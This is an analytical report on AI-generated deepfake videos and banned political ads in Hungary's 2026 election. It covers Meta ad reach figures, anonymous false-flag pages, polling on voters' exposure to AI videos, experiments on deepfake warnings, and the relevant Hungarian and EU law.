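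A video of the opposition leader in a straitjacket is easy to recognise as political, and so is a new ad from an organisation whose previous ads Meta had already classed as political dozens of times. Other political ads are harder to recognise for anyone who doesn't follow Hungarian politics, and Meta has to review ads in many languages. Meta could have stopped NEM from advertising altogether, but Liberties found no evidence that it did.

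Much less is known about political ads on Google. Hunyadi and colleagues report that the Hungarian government ran ads against "the West's puppets" who wanted to raise taxes, and that Google filed some under "Beauty and Personal Care" and others with the same text under "Arts and Entertainment". Liberties found no public evidence of banned advertising on YouTube on the scale seen on Facebook, but Google's public archive does not show ads that broke the ban. *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Arning's summary of the Liberties research, says this made it impossible to tell how many political ads, if any, had run there.

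Krekó and Molnár conclude that paid promotion made the difference between being barely seen and reaching a mass audience. NEM's four most popular advertised videos had 28 million, 17 million, 10 million and 10 million views, while comparable videos that it did not advertise in the same period had between 14,000 and 57,000.

NEM chose which videos to advertise, however, and probably did not pick its weakest ones. The promoted videos may therefore have been more striking or better made, and some might have done well without ads. Their view counts also varied widely. In December, the least popular had 121,000 views, so paying for ads did not guarantee an audience of millions.

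Still, quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Ten million views is about 175 times as many as the most-viewed unpromoted video received, and even the least-viewed promoted video received twice as many as that unpromoted one. NEM also posted the telephone video shortly after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán did. It had 1.8 million views on his page and 3.7 million on NEM's, where NEM promoted it with 15 ads. Because the video was the same, its quality can't explain why NEM's copy got more views.

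### Views and people

NEM's "Tisza Santa", the second most popular video, had 17 million views. Hungary has 8.1 million registered voters, so the views can't have come from 17 million different Hungarians. NEM promoted the video with seven ads, which Meta classed as political only after the campaign had ended.

Meta's archive shows that the ads reached at least 1.9 million different users, according to Demény and colleagues. If only these users had seen the video, they would have played it about nine times each on average. The real average was probably lower, because 1.9 million is a minimum and other people must have seen the video through shares or on NEM's own page. Facebook also starts videos automatically as people scroll, so a play doesn't mean that somebody watched to the end.

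The smaller number is the better guide to how many people saw the video. It equals almost a quarter of the electorate, but some of the accounts would have belonged to people who could not vote, and some people have more than one account. That is still a very large audience for a political advertisement, especially one that Meta's rules did not allow.

Adding up the reach of several ads can also mislead, because people who saw more than one ad are counted more than once. NEM's cartoon had six ads, each of which reached between 600,000 and one million users. The total could be as high as six million, even if only one million different people saw the ads.

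On 30 March, in the last two weeks of the campaign, somebody created a Facebook profile called "Spingler Károly" using a photo of a Russian businessman. The profile shared AI videos about Tisza's energy policy and advertised posts by pro-government influencers. Liberties, citing Lakmusz, reports that it spent over 1.89 million forints (about €5,000) on at least 34 ads, which 6.8 million users saw before Meta removed many of them. Lakmusz later gave slightly higher figures of over 2 million forints and more than 7 million users.

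The figure of seven million is much more likely to be the sum of the reach of all the ads than the number of different people who saw them. Seven million people would be nearly as many as there are voters in Hungary, and an unknown profile is unlikely to have reached that many in under two weeks on a small budget. The number of people could be far smaller, because the sum counts anyone who saw several ads more than once, but it was probably still large. The businessman's photo is poor evidence of a Russian operator, because anyone can copy a picture from the internet.

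### Four anonymous pages in Pest County 5

NEM advertised nationwide. The most concentrated campaign was in Pest County constituency no. 5, where four Facebook pages with unknown operators advertised AI videos. The constituency consists of Dunakeszi, Göd, Fót, Csömör and Csomád and has about 76,000 registered voters. Bence Tuzson of Fidesz won it in 2022 with 46% of the vote, later became justice minister and stood again in 2026.

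| Page | Created | Ads | Content | Highest reach of one ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not Our War | 20 Dec 2025 | 379 | Realistic war scenes | 25,920 |
| Not Our Path | 27 Feb 2026 | 112 | Realistic war scenes | 97,904 |
| Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures") | 19 Feb 2026 | 121 | Cartoons for the MKKP candidate and against Tisza's | 158,687 |
| Tiszta Jövőt! ("For a Clean Future!") | 17 Feb 2026 | 50 | Realistic videos for the DK candidate and against Tisza's | 115,283 |

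These figures from Voltsichina and colleagues replace Political Capital's totals of 380 ads for Not Our War and 93 for Not Our Path, published two days before the vote.

The page Not Our War showed Hungarian soldiers dying and the families they left behind. In one video, a groom receives his wedding ring, then the film cuts to the front, where he sets off a hand grenade and dies. Neither war page named a party, but both had the same message as the Fidesz film about the captured father.

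Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) reports that Not Our War had only 338 followers on 20 February, but its 15 videos had almost 800,000 plays. By then it had run 132 ads. Lakmusz found that 39 of them targeted the whole country and the other 93 targeted the five towns, although Demény and colleagues write that the page advertised exclusively in this constituency.

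Meta removed only one of the 70 ads the page launched in January, but 175 of the 233 launched in February and 65 of the 76 launched in March. Removals seem to have increased late in February, because Lakmusz found only 18 up to the 20th, all for violent images. Comparing the two counts suggests that the page launched around 170 ads in the last eight days of that month. Voltsichina and colleagues note that Meta acted only after the campaign had grown. Political Capital had also noticed the page in February, so outside attention may have helped.

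Meta treated the same material inconsistently. On 6 February the page launched ten ads for a video in which soldiers take away an expectant father, who dies at the front. Meta removed five within four days as too violent but let the other five, with the same content, run until 23 February. Meta removed another video as political, but it returned, ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts, slightly more than the number of voters in the constituency.

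Some pages posed as opposition supporters. One of them, Kutyakalandok, backed the local candidate of the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP). It used cartoons to claim that Tisza only barks while the dog bites, and that success for MKKP would mean legal cannabis. In one cartoon, it asked whether the Tisza candidate might be profiting from "Fidesz's robbery". The page posted nothing but ads, and Meta classed all 121 of them as political. Even so, it had at least one ad running every day from 20 February to 10 April.

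Tiszta Jövőt! copied DK's branding. Its videos showed lifelike versions of the real DK and Tisza candidates, praising the DK candidates and criticising the Tisza ones. They fit the definition of a deepfake better than the war videos do, because they showed identifiable people in scenes that never took place. Meta's archive doesn't record whether viewers saw a label identifying the videos as AI-generated.

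MKKP formally denied any connection to the pages, and the DK candidate told Lakmusz that he had nothing to do with the videos. This makes the pages false flags, whoever ran them. The denials are believable because neither party had an obvious reason to advertise anonymously for its own candidate, and both would have had to break Meta's rules to do it.

Voltsichina and colleagues consider splitting the opposition vote the most plausible purpose, since every voter who moved from Tisza to a small opposition party would have made it easier for Tuzson to win the seat. A real MKKP supporter could have made the dog cartoons, but that would not explain why a second page did the same for DK in the same five towns, two days apart.

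Voltsichina and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim a common origin for the four pages, but their summary implies one by referring to "the operation" across all four.

The evidence for a link is strongest between the two war pages, which promoted several identical videos to the same towns. A stranger could have copied the videos from one page and advertised them on the other, but would have had little reason to pay for that. The evidence linking these pages to the two false-flag pages is weaker, consisting only of timing, location and similar advertising habits. Separate people trying to help the same candidate might have behaved similarly.

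Some evidence also connects Not Our War with the Fidesz camp. Its name was the slogan of a petition by Fidelitas, the Fidesz youth organisation. The page's only two followers publicly visible to Lakmusz were the president of Fidelitas and a Fidesz county politician who had campaigned with Tuzson. The county politician had also shared the page's first video and commented on it three times.

However, Lakmusz found no official tie to Fidesz or Tuzson, and someone can follow a page without running it. Fidesz politicians would naturally like videos that repeated their party's message, and someone active in the area could easily have come across the ads. Any supporter could have borrowed the public slogan. These details don't show who paid for the ads, but they are a good reason to ask the two politicians what they knew.

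Besides the four pages, Liberties describes others that looked like local news or civic information and promoted Tuzson or his campaign themes. It counts hundreds of ads since the ban from pages that supported his campaign, including his official page, so the 662 anonymous ads were only part of the banned advertising in the constituency.

The reach figures need the same caution as NEM's. The most widely seen Kutyakalandok ad reached 158,687 accounts, more than twice the number of registered voters there, so many of the account holders could not have voted there. Meta estimates where its users are, and its count can include commuters, visitors and people registered elsewhere. Still, most local voters who use Facebook could have seen the ad.

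On 12 April Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies, including the one where Tuzson stood. The ads may still have had an effect, since Tuzson might have lost by more without them. By 4 August, three of the four pages were no longer available and the fourth, Kutyakalandok, had lost all its content. Nobody has publicly identified the people who ran or paid for any of the pages.

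## How convincing were the fakes?

Shortly before the election, just over a quarter of Hungarian adults said they had at some point mistaken an AI video for a real one. The true share was probably higher, because people can't report fakes they never recognised. But the question didn't cover particular campaign videos, and many of the most popular ones were made with little attempt at realism. Experiments abroad suggest that a deepfake can also influence people who know it is fake, although a clear warning greatly reduces the effect.

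### What Hungarians told the pollsters

The polling company Medián surveyed 1,000 adults by phone for Political Capital between 23 and 26 March 2026, less than three weeks before the vote. It weighted the answers to match census data on gender, age, education and type of settlement, according to Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal*. Demény and colleagues published the answers about AI videos.

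| Answer | Share | Base | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen political videos on social media that they thought AI had made or altered | 73% | All adults | 73% |
| Had at times been unsure whether a video was real | 52% | Those who had seen such videos | 38% |
| Had believed a video and later learned that AI had made or altered it | 37% | Probably those who had seen such videos | 27% |
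| Found such videos in politics entirely unacceptable | 90% | All adults | 90% |

Among people who had seen such videos, 28% came across them very often and another 43% fairly often.

It is unclear whether the 37% refers to all adults or only to those who had seen such videos. The English report and its Hungarian edition, *AI-alapú manipuláció* (Demény, Krekó et al., 2026), both attribute the figure to "respondents", which literally means all adults. But both give it directly after the 52%, which clearly covers only people who had seen such videos. In July, the Hungarian version of Political Capital's study of Fidesz's defeat stated that a third of those who had come across realistic deepfakes said the videos had deceived them. This is the clearest wording available, so 27% of all adults is the better estimate. That would be about 2.2 million of Hungary's 8.1 million registered voters, compared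 with 3 million under the literal reading.

The English version of the July study adds to the confusion by saying that the videos misled over a third of viewers and left "another 52%" uncertain, which implies that almost nine in ten were either misled or unsure. But the two groups must overlap, since someone could easily have been unsure about one video and fallen for another.

Even the lower figure doesn't measure the share of adults whom Fidesz deceived, because the question, as published, was whether people had ever believed a video that turned out to be AI-made. It covered videos on any subject and from any time, so someone fooled only by an AI-made cat video could truthfully have said yes.

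Demény and colleagues write in English that Medián's survey confirmed that the impact of AI videos "was massive in the campaign". In Hungarian they write only "significant", which is easier to defend. Two weeks before the survey, MCC Brussels had complained that people were describing AI as an "exceptional democratic emergency" without evidence. Medián's results are good evidence that AI videos were common and confusing, but not that they amounted to an emergency.

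Only 3% of respondents found AI-made or manipulated videos in politics even somewhat acceptable. Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election fraud* (2025) also reports strong disapproval in an earlier poll, which Publicus Institute conducted by telephone in November 2025 for the left-leaning newspaper Népszava. In it, 81% agreed that deceiving people with fake videos was election fraud, including 69% of Fidesz voters and 95% of opposition voters. The large majority isn't surprising, because a statement that already calls the videos deceptive is hard to disagree with. A more useful result is that 85% thought a law on AI in political campaigns was necessary.

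People agreed much less about who was to blame. Telex reports that 78% of opposition supporters thought Fidesz was using AI videos deceptively. Among undecided voters, 26% thought this of Fidesz and 4% of Tisza. By then, NEM's cartoon and its video of the conscription raid were circulating. Many undecided voters either had not seen them or did not consider them deceptive.

### Why Tisza supporters noticed more AI

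In Medián's survey, 88% of Tisza supporters but only 53% of Fidesz supporters had seen political videos that they thought were AI-made. Younger and better-educated people were also more likely to report seeing them, while gender and type of settlement made little difference.

It seems unlikely that AI videos reached so few Fidesz supporters. NEM's advertisements reached very large audiences, and government supporters had good reason to follow the pages that posted the videos. Some of them may have watched the videos without wondering whether they were made with AI. But Tisza supporters had heard their leader, Magyar, complain about deepfakes for months and had a motive to suspect any video that made him look bad.

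Demény and colleagues recognise part of this problem, writing that the figures for age and education may reflect how often people noticed such videos as well as how often they saw them. Age could also explain part of the gap between the parties. If Tisza's supporters were younger and spent more time on social media, they would have seen more AI videos whatever they thought of Magyar. The published results don't separate the effects of age and party.

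Of the respondents, 63% said they could recognise AI videos and 14% said they couldn't. Only 14% thought the average user could. On a five-point scale, people aged 18 to 29 rated their own ability at 4.3 on average, and those aged 65 and over rated theirs below 3. Tisza supporters averaged more than 4 and Fidesz supporters 3.2.

Political Capital concludes that people overestimate their ability to spot AI videos. Respondents' answers about themselves and about the average person conflict, because if 63% of people can spot AI videos, the average person can. But respondents might have been right about themselves and too pessimistic about others. Medián didn't test anyone's ability, so its survey can't show which judgment was wrong.

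Research elsewhere suggests that overconfidence is at least part of the explanation. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, describes a study in which people overestimated their ability to tell deepfakes from real videos. It also cites research in which people did no better than chance. Overconfidence is understandable because people remember the fakes they caught and usually never find out about those they missed. The Hungarian campaign also gave people a lot of practice with obvious fakes. Anyone could see that the video of Magyar and Zelensky sharing a plastic bathtub was fake, but recognising it doesn't mean a person would recognise the pension deepfake.

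### What people could not report

Anyone who believed a deepfake and never learned it was fake would have told Medián that this had never happened to them. The most convincing fakes are therefore the least likely to show up in the survey. Other respondents may have raised the figures by counting genuine footage as AI-made because it looked odd or they disliked what it showed.

Voters may also have blamed AI for ordinary editing. For example, according to EDMO, the NATO statement that Foreign Minister Péter Szijjártó had spliced together seemed to promise Ukraine "troops on the ground, jets in the air, ships on the Black Sea". A voter who believed the statement and later read a correction might well have remembered it as an AI fake.

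Sometimes viewers could recognise a fake only by comparing it with genuine pictures. BBC's *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years* describes very realistic AI images of police arresting Ukrainians, which a pro-government outlet presented as fact. The officers' uniforms and the Ukrainians' clothes didn't match those in the genuine pictures on the Hungarian government's Facebook page, but few readers would have looked those up. One of Facebook's fact-checking partners rated the post "partly false".

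To measure how convincing the Hungarian fakes were, researchers would have to show people a mix of unlabelled fake and genuine campaign clips, which they can't do in a telephone interview. They would also have to count both the fakes that people believed and the genuine clips that they rejected, because counting only the fakes would make people who distrust everything seem good at spotting them.

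### Six fake news reports

The AI videos from the anonymous TikTok account BrüsszelÜzem were a more serious attempt at realism than most in the campaign. By 16 March, its six fabricated news reports about Magyar's temper had 385,000 views and 5,400 likes, according to Lee and Roache.

In one report, a newsreader announces that Magyar "has shown his true face" and warns that some viewers may find the footage disturbing. The clips that follow are genuine and show Magyar at press events, looking somewhat annoyed by technical problems. A behavioural scientist called Dr. Zoltán Ferenczi then says by telephone that such behaviour is often a sign of suppressed aggression and can become physical. Lee and Roache found no evidence that Ferenczi exists.

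Lee and Roache ran all six reports through Hive, an AI-detection program, which rated the newsreader and the guest experts as AI-generated with 100% certainty. They also noticed that the newsreader blinked too fast and that his or her face stayed unusually still during speech. These findings are strong evidence that AI made the reports, but they don't establish whether ordinary viewers noticed, because Lee and Roache were looking for flaws and most TikTok users are scrolling on a phone.

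Deepfakes are harder to detect on a small screen, and people are less likely to spot one they agree with, according to earlier research cited by University of Bristol psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. If this applies to Hungary, BrüsszelÜzem's reports would have been most convincing to people who already disliked Magyar.

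The footage of Magyar was real, so viewers could recognise the newsreader as fake and still accept the clips as evidence of a bad temper. The deception lay mostly in how the reports interpreted the clips, and the invented scientist gave that interpretation authority. A human actor could have read the same script with much the same effect, but AI made the reports cheaper and let their makers stay anonymous without hiring anyone.

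The reports averaged about 64,000 views each, compared with 8,000 for videos on Hunywood, the account that posted labelled deepfakes of film stars. This is weak evidence that realism helped. Viewers may have been more interested in videos that looked like news, but the accounts may also have differed in age, in how often TikTok recommended them or in whether somebody bought views.

The number of likes doesn't show how many people believed the reports. There were about 14 likes for every 1,000 views, and some may have come from people who simply enjoyed seeing Magyar mocked.

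### Do warnings work?

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a deepfake still influences people after a warning. They ran three experiments, two in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, with 673 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made their own deepfakes so that nobody could have seen the videos before.

In the first two experiments, participants watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local official, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by replacing one actor's face with another's. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. In the third experiment, Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, admits that someone saw her eating meat. The researchers made this deepfake with generative AI trained on a three-minute recording of an actor.

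Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. After watching, everyone rated how likely it was that the person had done it, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), and explained their answer. The table shows the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

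| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official (second experiment) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video of the official (second experiment) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer (third experiment) | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Real video of the influencer (third experiment) | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

The deepfakes were about as convincing as the real videos when participants received no warning, and roughly half of participants still relied on them after a specific warning. The result was similar in the first experiment, where 53% of people who had read the specific warning relied on the deepfake, compared with 12% of the control group, who had not heard the confession. According to the abstract, "most participants" relied on a flagged deepfake. A slim majority did so across the three experiments combined, but not in the second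 experiment alone.

On average, people who watched the flagged deepfake also rated Carter as more likely to be guilty than the control group did. The difference, divided by the typical spread of the answers (Cohen's *d*), was 0.96 in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.28) and 0.60 in the second (0.14 to 1.05). A *d* of 0.5 usually counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The second estimate is imprecise because only 34 people saw the deepfake with a specific warning.

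The third experiment's *d* of 0.53 measures how much less convincing the flagged deepfake was than the real video shown without a warning. Because the experiment had no control group, it can't show how much the deepfake still influenced viewers despite the warning.

Because some participants may not have believed the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had read a warning and said afterwards that the video was fake. Between 45% and 54% of them still relied on the video. The result most relevant to an election came from the first experiment, in which people who had watched the flagged deepfake considered Carter much less suitable for public office than the control group did (*d* = 1.02).

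Still, in the second experiment, the specific warning removed more than 60% of the deepfake's effect. The deepfake raised the average guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group without a warning, but by only 0.91 with it. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that regulators should also consider removing or banning deepfakes, but their results are a good argument for prominent warnings.

A serious objection to applying these results to real politicians is that Carter doesn't exist, so the participants had nothing to go on except the video. They may have understood the question as being about a story in which Carter confesses. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, but they found no sign of such confusion in the participants' written explanations.

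Hungarians already knew a lot about Magyar, and most had a firm opinion. A single flagged video probably influenced them less than the confession influenced people who had never heard of Carter. Repetition could have made up some of the difference, but the experiments didn't test it. Demény and colleagues cite the study when they write that deepfakes can leave a particularly persistent impression even when viewers know they are fake. The study supports the claim that a flagged deepfake can influence people, but it didn't test how long the influence lasts, because participants answered right after watching.

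Other research points in a similar direction. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study published in *Communication Research* in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who suspected a fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* examined a fake witness who accuses someone else of a crime, which is closer to BrüsszelÜzem's invented scientist than Carter's confession is. As the title indicates, giving people extra reasons to doubt the witness did not make deepfake warnings more effective.

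Petra Aczél, a Hungarian communication researcher, made the same point about the campaign in October 2025. People can believe even labelled AI content with visible glitches because they react to it emotionally, she said, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*. Emotion may well matter, but it is probably not essential, since a story about a vegan eating a burger is not very upsetting.

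The experimental warning was a full sentence that participants read before the video. Most labels in the Hungarian campaign were easier to miss, such as Facebook's small tag, which didn't appear in web browsers. In his caption to the telephone video, Viktor Orbán said that AI had made it, which was much closer to the experimental warning.

Even a perfect label on that video would not have refuted its message that Magyar took orders from abroad. In the Medián survey, 56% of Fidesz supporters believed that foreign governments and international organisations controlled the Hungarian opposition, while 58% of all respondents rejected the claim. Someone who believed the claim could know that the telephone call was invented and still think it portrayed Magyar fairly. The survey doesn't show that AI videos created this belief, since Fidesz had also spread it on billboards.

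### Did anyone dismiss real footage as AI?

Convincing fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence, such as recordings, as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage of doing so the *liar's dividend*.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that the tactic can work. When they falsely told participants that the real video of Carter was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. A false warning about Amelia Palmer's real confession had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Even the general warning lowered the average guilt rating for the real video of Carter from 2.18 to 1.49, although it didn't make people significantly more likely to call the video a fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

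Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling reports of a scandal misinformation, using scandals involving real American politicians and more than 15,000 participants. The tactic worked against written reports but less well against video. A Hungarian politician facing a genuine recording might therefore have gained little by blaming AI.

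Demény and colleagues warn of the liar's dividend but don't name any Hungarian politician who benefited from it. When the Kremlin and Orbán's government dismissed the Financial Times report as fake, they were denying a newspaper's claims rather than the authenticity of a recording, and neither blamed AI.

Fidesz had a much better opportunity to dismiss evidence as fake when journalists published leaked conversations between Szijjártó and his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov. According to Political Capital, the government denied wrongdoing and presented the leaks as a wiretapping scandal. That defence makes little sense if the conversations were invented. The government may have thought that a claim of fakery would be too easy to disprove, or that complaining about spies suited a party that campaigned on sovereignty.

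Tisza's warnings about coming smears are harder to judge. Political Capital believes the party weakened several attacks by predicting them, including one over an alleged sex video of two prominent Tisza figures. It thinks the warning may have discouraged pro-government media from fully using the story. Such warnings are a sensible defence against fakes, but they would also protect a politician from a genuine recording, because supporters would already have a reason to distrust it.

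Medián found that 52% of people who had seen AI videos were sometimes unsure what was real. Some of them may have doubted genuine footage. Medián did not ask which videos they had doubted, so there is no way to tell how much of this uncertainty was misplaced.

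## Which laws applied?

Hungarian law gave Péter Magyar several ways to act against the pension deepfake, in which he appears to say that the state should tax some pensions. But these could help him only after the video was public. He filed a criminal complaint, but its outcome is not known. The EU rule that requires people to disclose deepfakes took effect sixteen weeks after the election.

Hungary has no law specifically about AI in political communication. Demény and colleagues explain that liability under Hungarian law depends on whether a person broke a rule, not on which tool they used. Balázs Orbán, the Fidesz campaign director who posted the video, was therefore in roughly the same legal position as if he had hired an impersonator.

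### The criminal complaint

Section 226/A of the Criminal Code covers making a false audio or video recording that could damage someone's honour, and section 226/B covers publishing one. The pension video was clearly false and showed a real person. It is harder to say whether it damaged Magyar's honour. Taxing pensions is an unpopular but legitimate policy, so a court might have treated a false claim about it as dishonest campaigning rather than a crime. The Fidesz clip in which Magyar seems to smash a cardboard Orbán might have been an easier case, because it showed him behaving violently.

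Prosecutors would also have had to find out who made the video and what that person intended. Balázs Orbán's claim that he was exposing Tisza's real plans could have helped him argue that he wanted to inform voters rather than defame anyone.

Magyar announced his complaint on 29 October 2025. Mérték confirmed in a September 2026 review that he had filed one over AI-generated content, but did not name the video or give an outcome. No charge or judgment over the pension video is publicly known. The authorities had 166 days between the post and the election, and any action they took had no visible effect on the campaign.

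Complaints from the government side could also remain unresolved until after the campaign. In the campaign's last weeks, the minister Gergely Gulyás accused the journalist Szabolcs Panyi of spying, and police rejected the complaint only after the vote.

The opposition politician Ákos Hadházy also went to the police over an AI video in which Hunyadi, presumably the medieval commander, slaps him. Nobody could have taken the video for a real event, though it may well have been insulting. If prosecutors treated it as a crime, a lot of ordinary political satire would be at risk of prosecution too.

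### Civil law and election complaints

Magyar could also have sued under section 2:42 of the Civil Code, which protects human dignity and other personality rights. He would not have needed to persuade the police, and a court could have ordered Balázs Orbán to stop, apologise and pay compensation. Demény and colleagues think using AI can make the person responsible more culpable.

The main problem with a lawsuit is time. Tisza waited about three months for a first ruling on the forged 600-page programme, and Index published its correction only after the election. At that speed, Magyar would have had a first ruling on the pension video in late January, before the vote but probably after most people who saw the video had seen it.

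Courts can act faster, as the temporary ban on the Bors special edition showed, but with a greater risk of silencing lawful speech. Magyar also could not easily have used the correction procedure that worked against Index, because it applies to the press and Balázs Orbán had posted the video on his own Facebook page.

Election law works much faster. A complaint must reach the election commission within three days of the breach, and the commission then normally has three days to decide. Tisza used this route successfully against the state broadcaster. On 21 February, the first day of the official campaign, the Facebook page of Kossuth Rádió presented almost no party except Fidesz–KDNP. The page's operators argued that a Facebook page was not a media service, but the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, found a "glaring disproportion" and prohibited them from repeating the offence.

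The ruling confirms that a Facebook post can break election rules, but it would have been a weak precedent for the pension video. State media have a duty to be balanced that a campaign director does not have, and the video appeared almost four months before the official campaign began. An order not to do it again would not have helped much either, since the damage came from a single video.

Mérték criticises the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH) for not acting on its own initiative against obviously problematic AI content. It argues that the authority had some room to act even against the platforms, because it is Hungary's coordinator for the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms. According to a headline on the news site 444 that Mérték cites, the authority's president was sure that the Fidesz film in which captors shoot a girl's father had nothing to do with the authority.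 That is a defensible reading of its powers over a single video, but it doesn't explain why the authority couldn't have raised the wider problem with Facebook.

### The EU rules and their dates

Several EU rules were relevant to AI in the campaign, but the most relevant one came too late.

| Rule | Applies from | In force on 12 April 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on seriously harmful manipulative AI systems | February 2025 | Yes |
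| TTPA: transparency of political advertising | 10 October 2025 | Yes, but Hungary had named no authority |
| AI Act, Article 50: visible disclosure of deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No |
| AI Act, Article 50: hidden marks from AI systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | No |
| AI Act: controls on high-risk systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | No |

The TTPA does not require political ads to be true. It was also of little use against the pension video, because Demény and colleagues report no paid promotion for it. It was more relevant to NEM's ads, but nobody in Hungary was responsible for enforcing it. Liberties reports that Mérték asked the justice ministry which authority it had chosen to enforce the law and what penalties it had set. In January 2026 the ministry answered that it "does not process data" on this. The ministry had a conflict of interest, because hundreds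 of anonymous ads benefited the campaign of its minister, Bence Tuzson.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems was already in force, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the Hungarian videos. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Fidesz used ordinary video generators to make deceptive films, and it would have been very hard to prove that a particular film had seriously harmed anyone.

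The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In April, before the amendment took effect, Demény and colleagues gave the start date as 2 August 2026. The December 2027 date applies to systems intended to influence elections. The delay probably makes little difference to campaign videos, because a general video generator is not built to influence elections.

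Article 50 is much more relevant. Since August, people who use AI to make a deepfake have had to disclose this visibly, and companies that offer generative AI have had to put machine-readable marks in its output. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) notes that people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. A campaign director could hardly have claimed that exemption, but he might have argued that he had only posted a video somebody else had made, since the AI Act covers making AI content and not distributing it.

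The war film is a less certain case. Under Article 50, a deepfake has to resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "deepfake", but a strict reading could still exclude an invented soldier in an imagined war. NEM's cartoons almost certainly fall outside it, because nobody would think they were authentic. For obviously satirical or fictional works that do count as deepfakes, Article 50 requires only disclosure, made in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

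The European Commission has also been preparing a Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI content. It published the second draft on 5 March 2026, so the code was still unfinished when Hungarians voted. In July, the Commission published guidelines that explain, among other things, what counts as a deepfake.

### Would a label have mattered?

A label would probably have helped with the pension video, because the deception depended on viewers believing that Magyar was really speaking. Experiments suggest that a clear warning considerably weakens a deepfake's influence but does not remove it. A better correction than "made with AI" would have told viewers that Magyar never said those words. With only the AI label, some might have concluded that Fidesz had used AI to illustrate a real statement.

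Labelling many of the other videos as AI-generated would have changed very little. For example, Viktor Orbán openly presented the telephone video as AI-made, and its message did not depend on anyone believing the call was real.

Platforms also fail to label many deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 recent posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts examine 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, fewer than a third of the pension video's 500,000.

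The researchers then uploaded content from ten popular AI tools with the standard hidden signals that identify it as AI-made. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads, even though the signals should have made them easy to identify. The platforms also often removed the signals afterwards, which makes it harder for another platform to recognise a copy.

The study did not cover Facebook, where most of the Hungarian videos appeared. The closest comparison is Instagram, which has the same owner. In an earlier test cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram automatically labelled only 14% of AI uploads, but that test covered fewer AI models, and the platforms may have improved since.

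Meta's rules on when to add a label were also narrow. The company told the Oversight Board that it had not labelled the short clip of Magyar raging about campaign calls partly because the user had posted it "well before" the election. The user posted the clip on 4 November, a week after the pension video. If Meta had applied the same reasoning to the pension video, it might not have labelled that one either, although it was not a joke.

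EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organisations, told the Oversight Board that Meta's threshold for labelling was too high. It wanted a label whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, not only when the risk is "particularly high". This seems right for an election, where parties start campaigning long before the official date. But the Board never decided the question. It dropped the case on 12 May because the user had deleted the post (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

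YouTube has a stricter rule than Meta. According to Demény and colleagues, YouTube removes videos that misrepresent a candidate even if they are labeled, so it could have taken down the pension deepfake. Meta's general policy since 2024 has been to label deepfakes and leave them up.

Labels have disadvantages too. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research which found that labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI and more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. The second effect is especially worrying when platforms miss two-thirds of deepfakes. Other studies found that people engage less with labelled posts, which gives campaigners a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

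### Proposals for reform

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 71 new laws, policies and proposals worldwide on false or harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. Earlier measures often banned "false information" in general, while newer ones more often deal with specific harms such as deepfakes, give victims a remedy or require AI content to be marked.

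Magyar's proposal was closer to the older type. About a year before the election, the pro-Fidesz influencer Dániel Bohár published a doctored picture with a Ukrainian flag taken from Wikipedia. According to Hungarian Conservative, Magyar promised that a Tisza government would criminalize such falsifications and that an independent media authority would be "empowered to shut down the media outlets that publish them".

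Closing a newspaper or website over a fake picture would be a drastic penalty, and a later government could use the same power against its critics. Abbas and colleagues note that courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let authorities decide what was true. The proposal also would not have addressed the pension video, because Balázs Orbán did not need a media outlet to publish it.

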